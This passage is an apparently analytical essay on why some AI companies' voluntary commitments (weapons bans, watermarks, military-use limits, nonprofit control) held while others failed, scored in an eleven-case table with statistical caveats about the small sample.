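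**Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026.** Google abandoned its ban on weapons work, while Anthropic has so far kept its two limits on military use. Cost relative to revenue poorly explains the difference. Even the cloud contract that Google passed up in 2018 would have brought in at most about $1 billion a year, or 0.3% of its parent company's 2024 revenue. Anthropic risked a larger share of its income. The leaders' convictions could explain why Anthropic's limits have lasted, but so could the limits' narrower scope or the much shorter time they have been tested.

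### Eleven cases side by side

The table applies six of the possible explanations to eleven cases. The scores are judgements about the situation when the company kept or abandoned the commitment, or decided whether to release the product. "Hard to undo" means that the people who would profit from a reversal could not easily make it happen.

| Case | Cheap? | Good for business? | Hard to undo? | Outsiders could check? | Legally binding? | Rivals did the same? |
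|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held so far** | | | | | | |
| AlphaFold database | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Google's text watermark | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic's military limits | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Partly | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
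| **Failed** | | | | | | |
| Google's weapons ban | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI's text watermark | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| xAI's limit on lying | Unclear | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o update | Unclear | No | No | No | No | Unclear |

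None of the five commitments that held was clearly expensive, and three of them also served the business to some extent. None of the six that failed would have served the business, as far as the company could tell at the time. Both commitments that were hard to undo survived, but they also had the most legal backing, so the table can't show whether the law protected them or something else made them hard to reverse. For example, DeepMind could not have taken back the protein structures people had already downloaded, even without a licence.

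Whether outsiders can check a developer's conduct does not predict success in these cases. xAI broke its limit on lying within a week, although outsiders could easily see that it had. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though nobody outside the company could inspect it. This is consistent with the research on other industries, because King and Lenox were writing about outsiders who could punish a company as well as watch it. No outsider had the power to stop xAI's release. The attorneys general who preserved the nonprofit's control of OpenAI could both see the plan and obstruct it.

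The table offers little evidence about the effect of rivals, because they seldom took the same step in either group. OpenAI did not follow Google when it released its watermark in 2024, but one rival taking the same step may not be enough to protect a company from losing users. Short and Toffel's finding about closely watched competitors is better evidence that rivals matter.

The columns leave out two possible explanations: leaders' convictions and employees' bargaining power. The best evidence of leaders' convictions is usually the act itself, so using them to explain the act would be circular. Employees' bargaining power has contributed to both successes and failures, since it got Google out of Project Maven but also helped defeat OpenAI's board.

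Even the clearest patterns could be accidents. If five of the eleven commitments had survived by luck, there would be an 18% chance that the two hardest to undo were both among them, and a 6% chance that the three with some business benefit all were. Trying six explanations makes it more likely that at least one will seem to fit. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, and eleven cases cover only a few of them. The cases are also well-known decisions with clear outcomes, not a random sample, and anyone who scores them already knows how they ended.

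A better test would be to list every commitment on the day a company made it, follow them all for years, and compare the companies with others that had promised nothing. King and Lenox could do something close to this because American law required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers do not have to publish comparable figures on how much they spend on safety, how often they delay a model or how many of their own rules they break.
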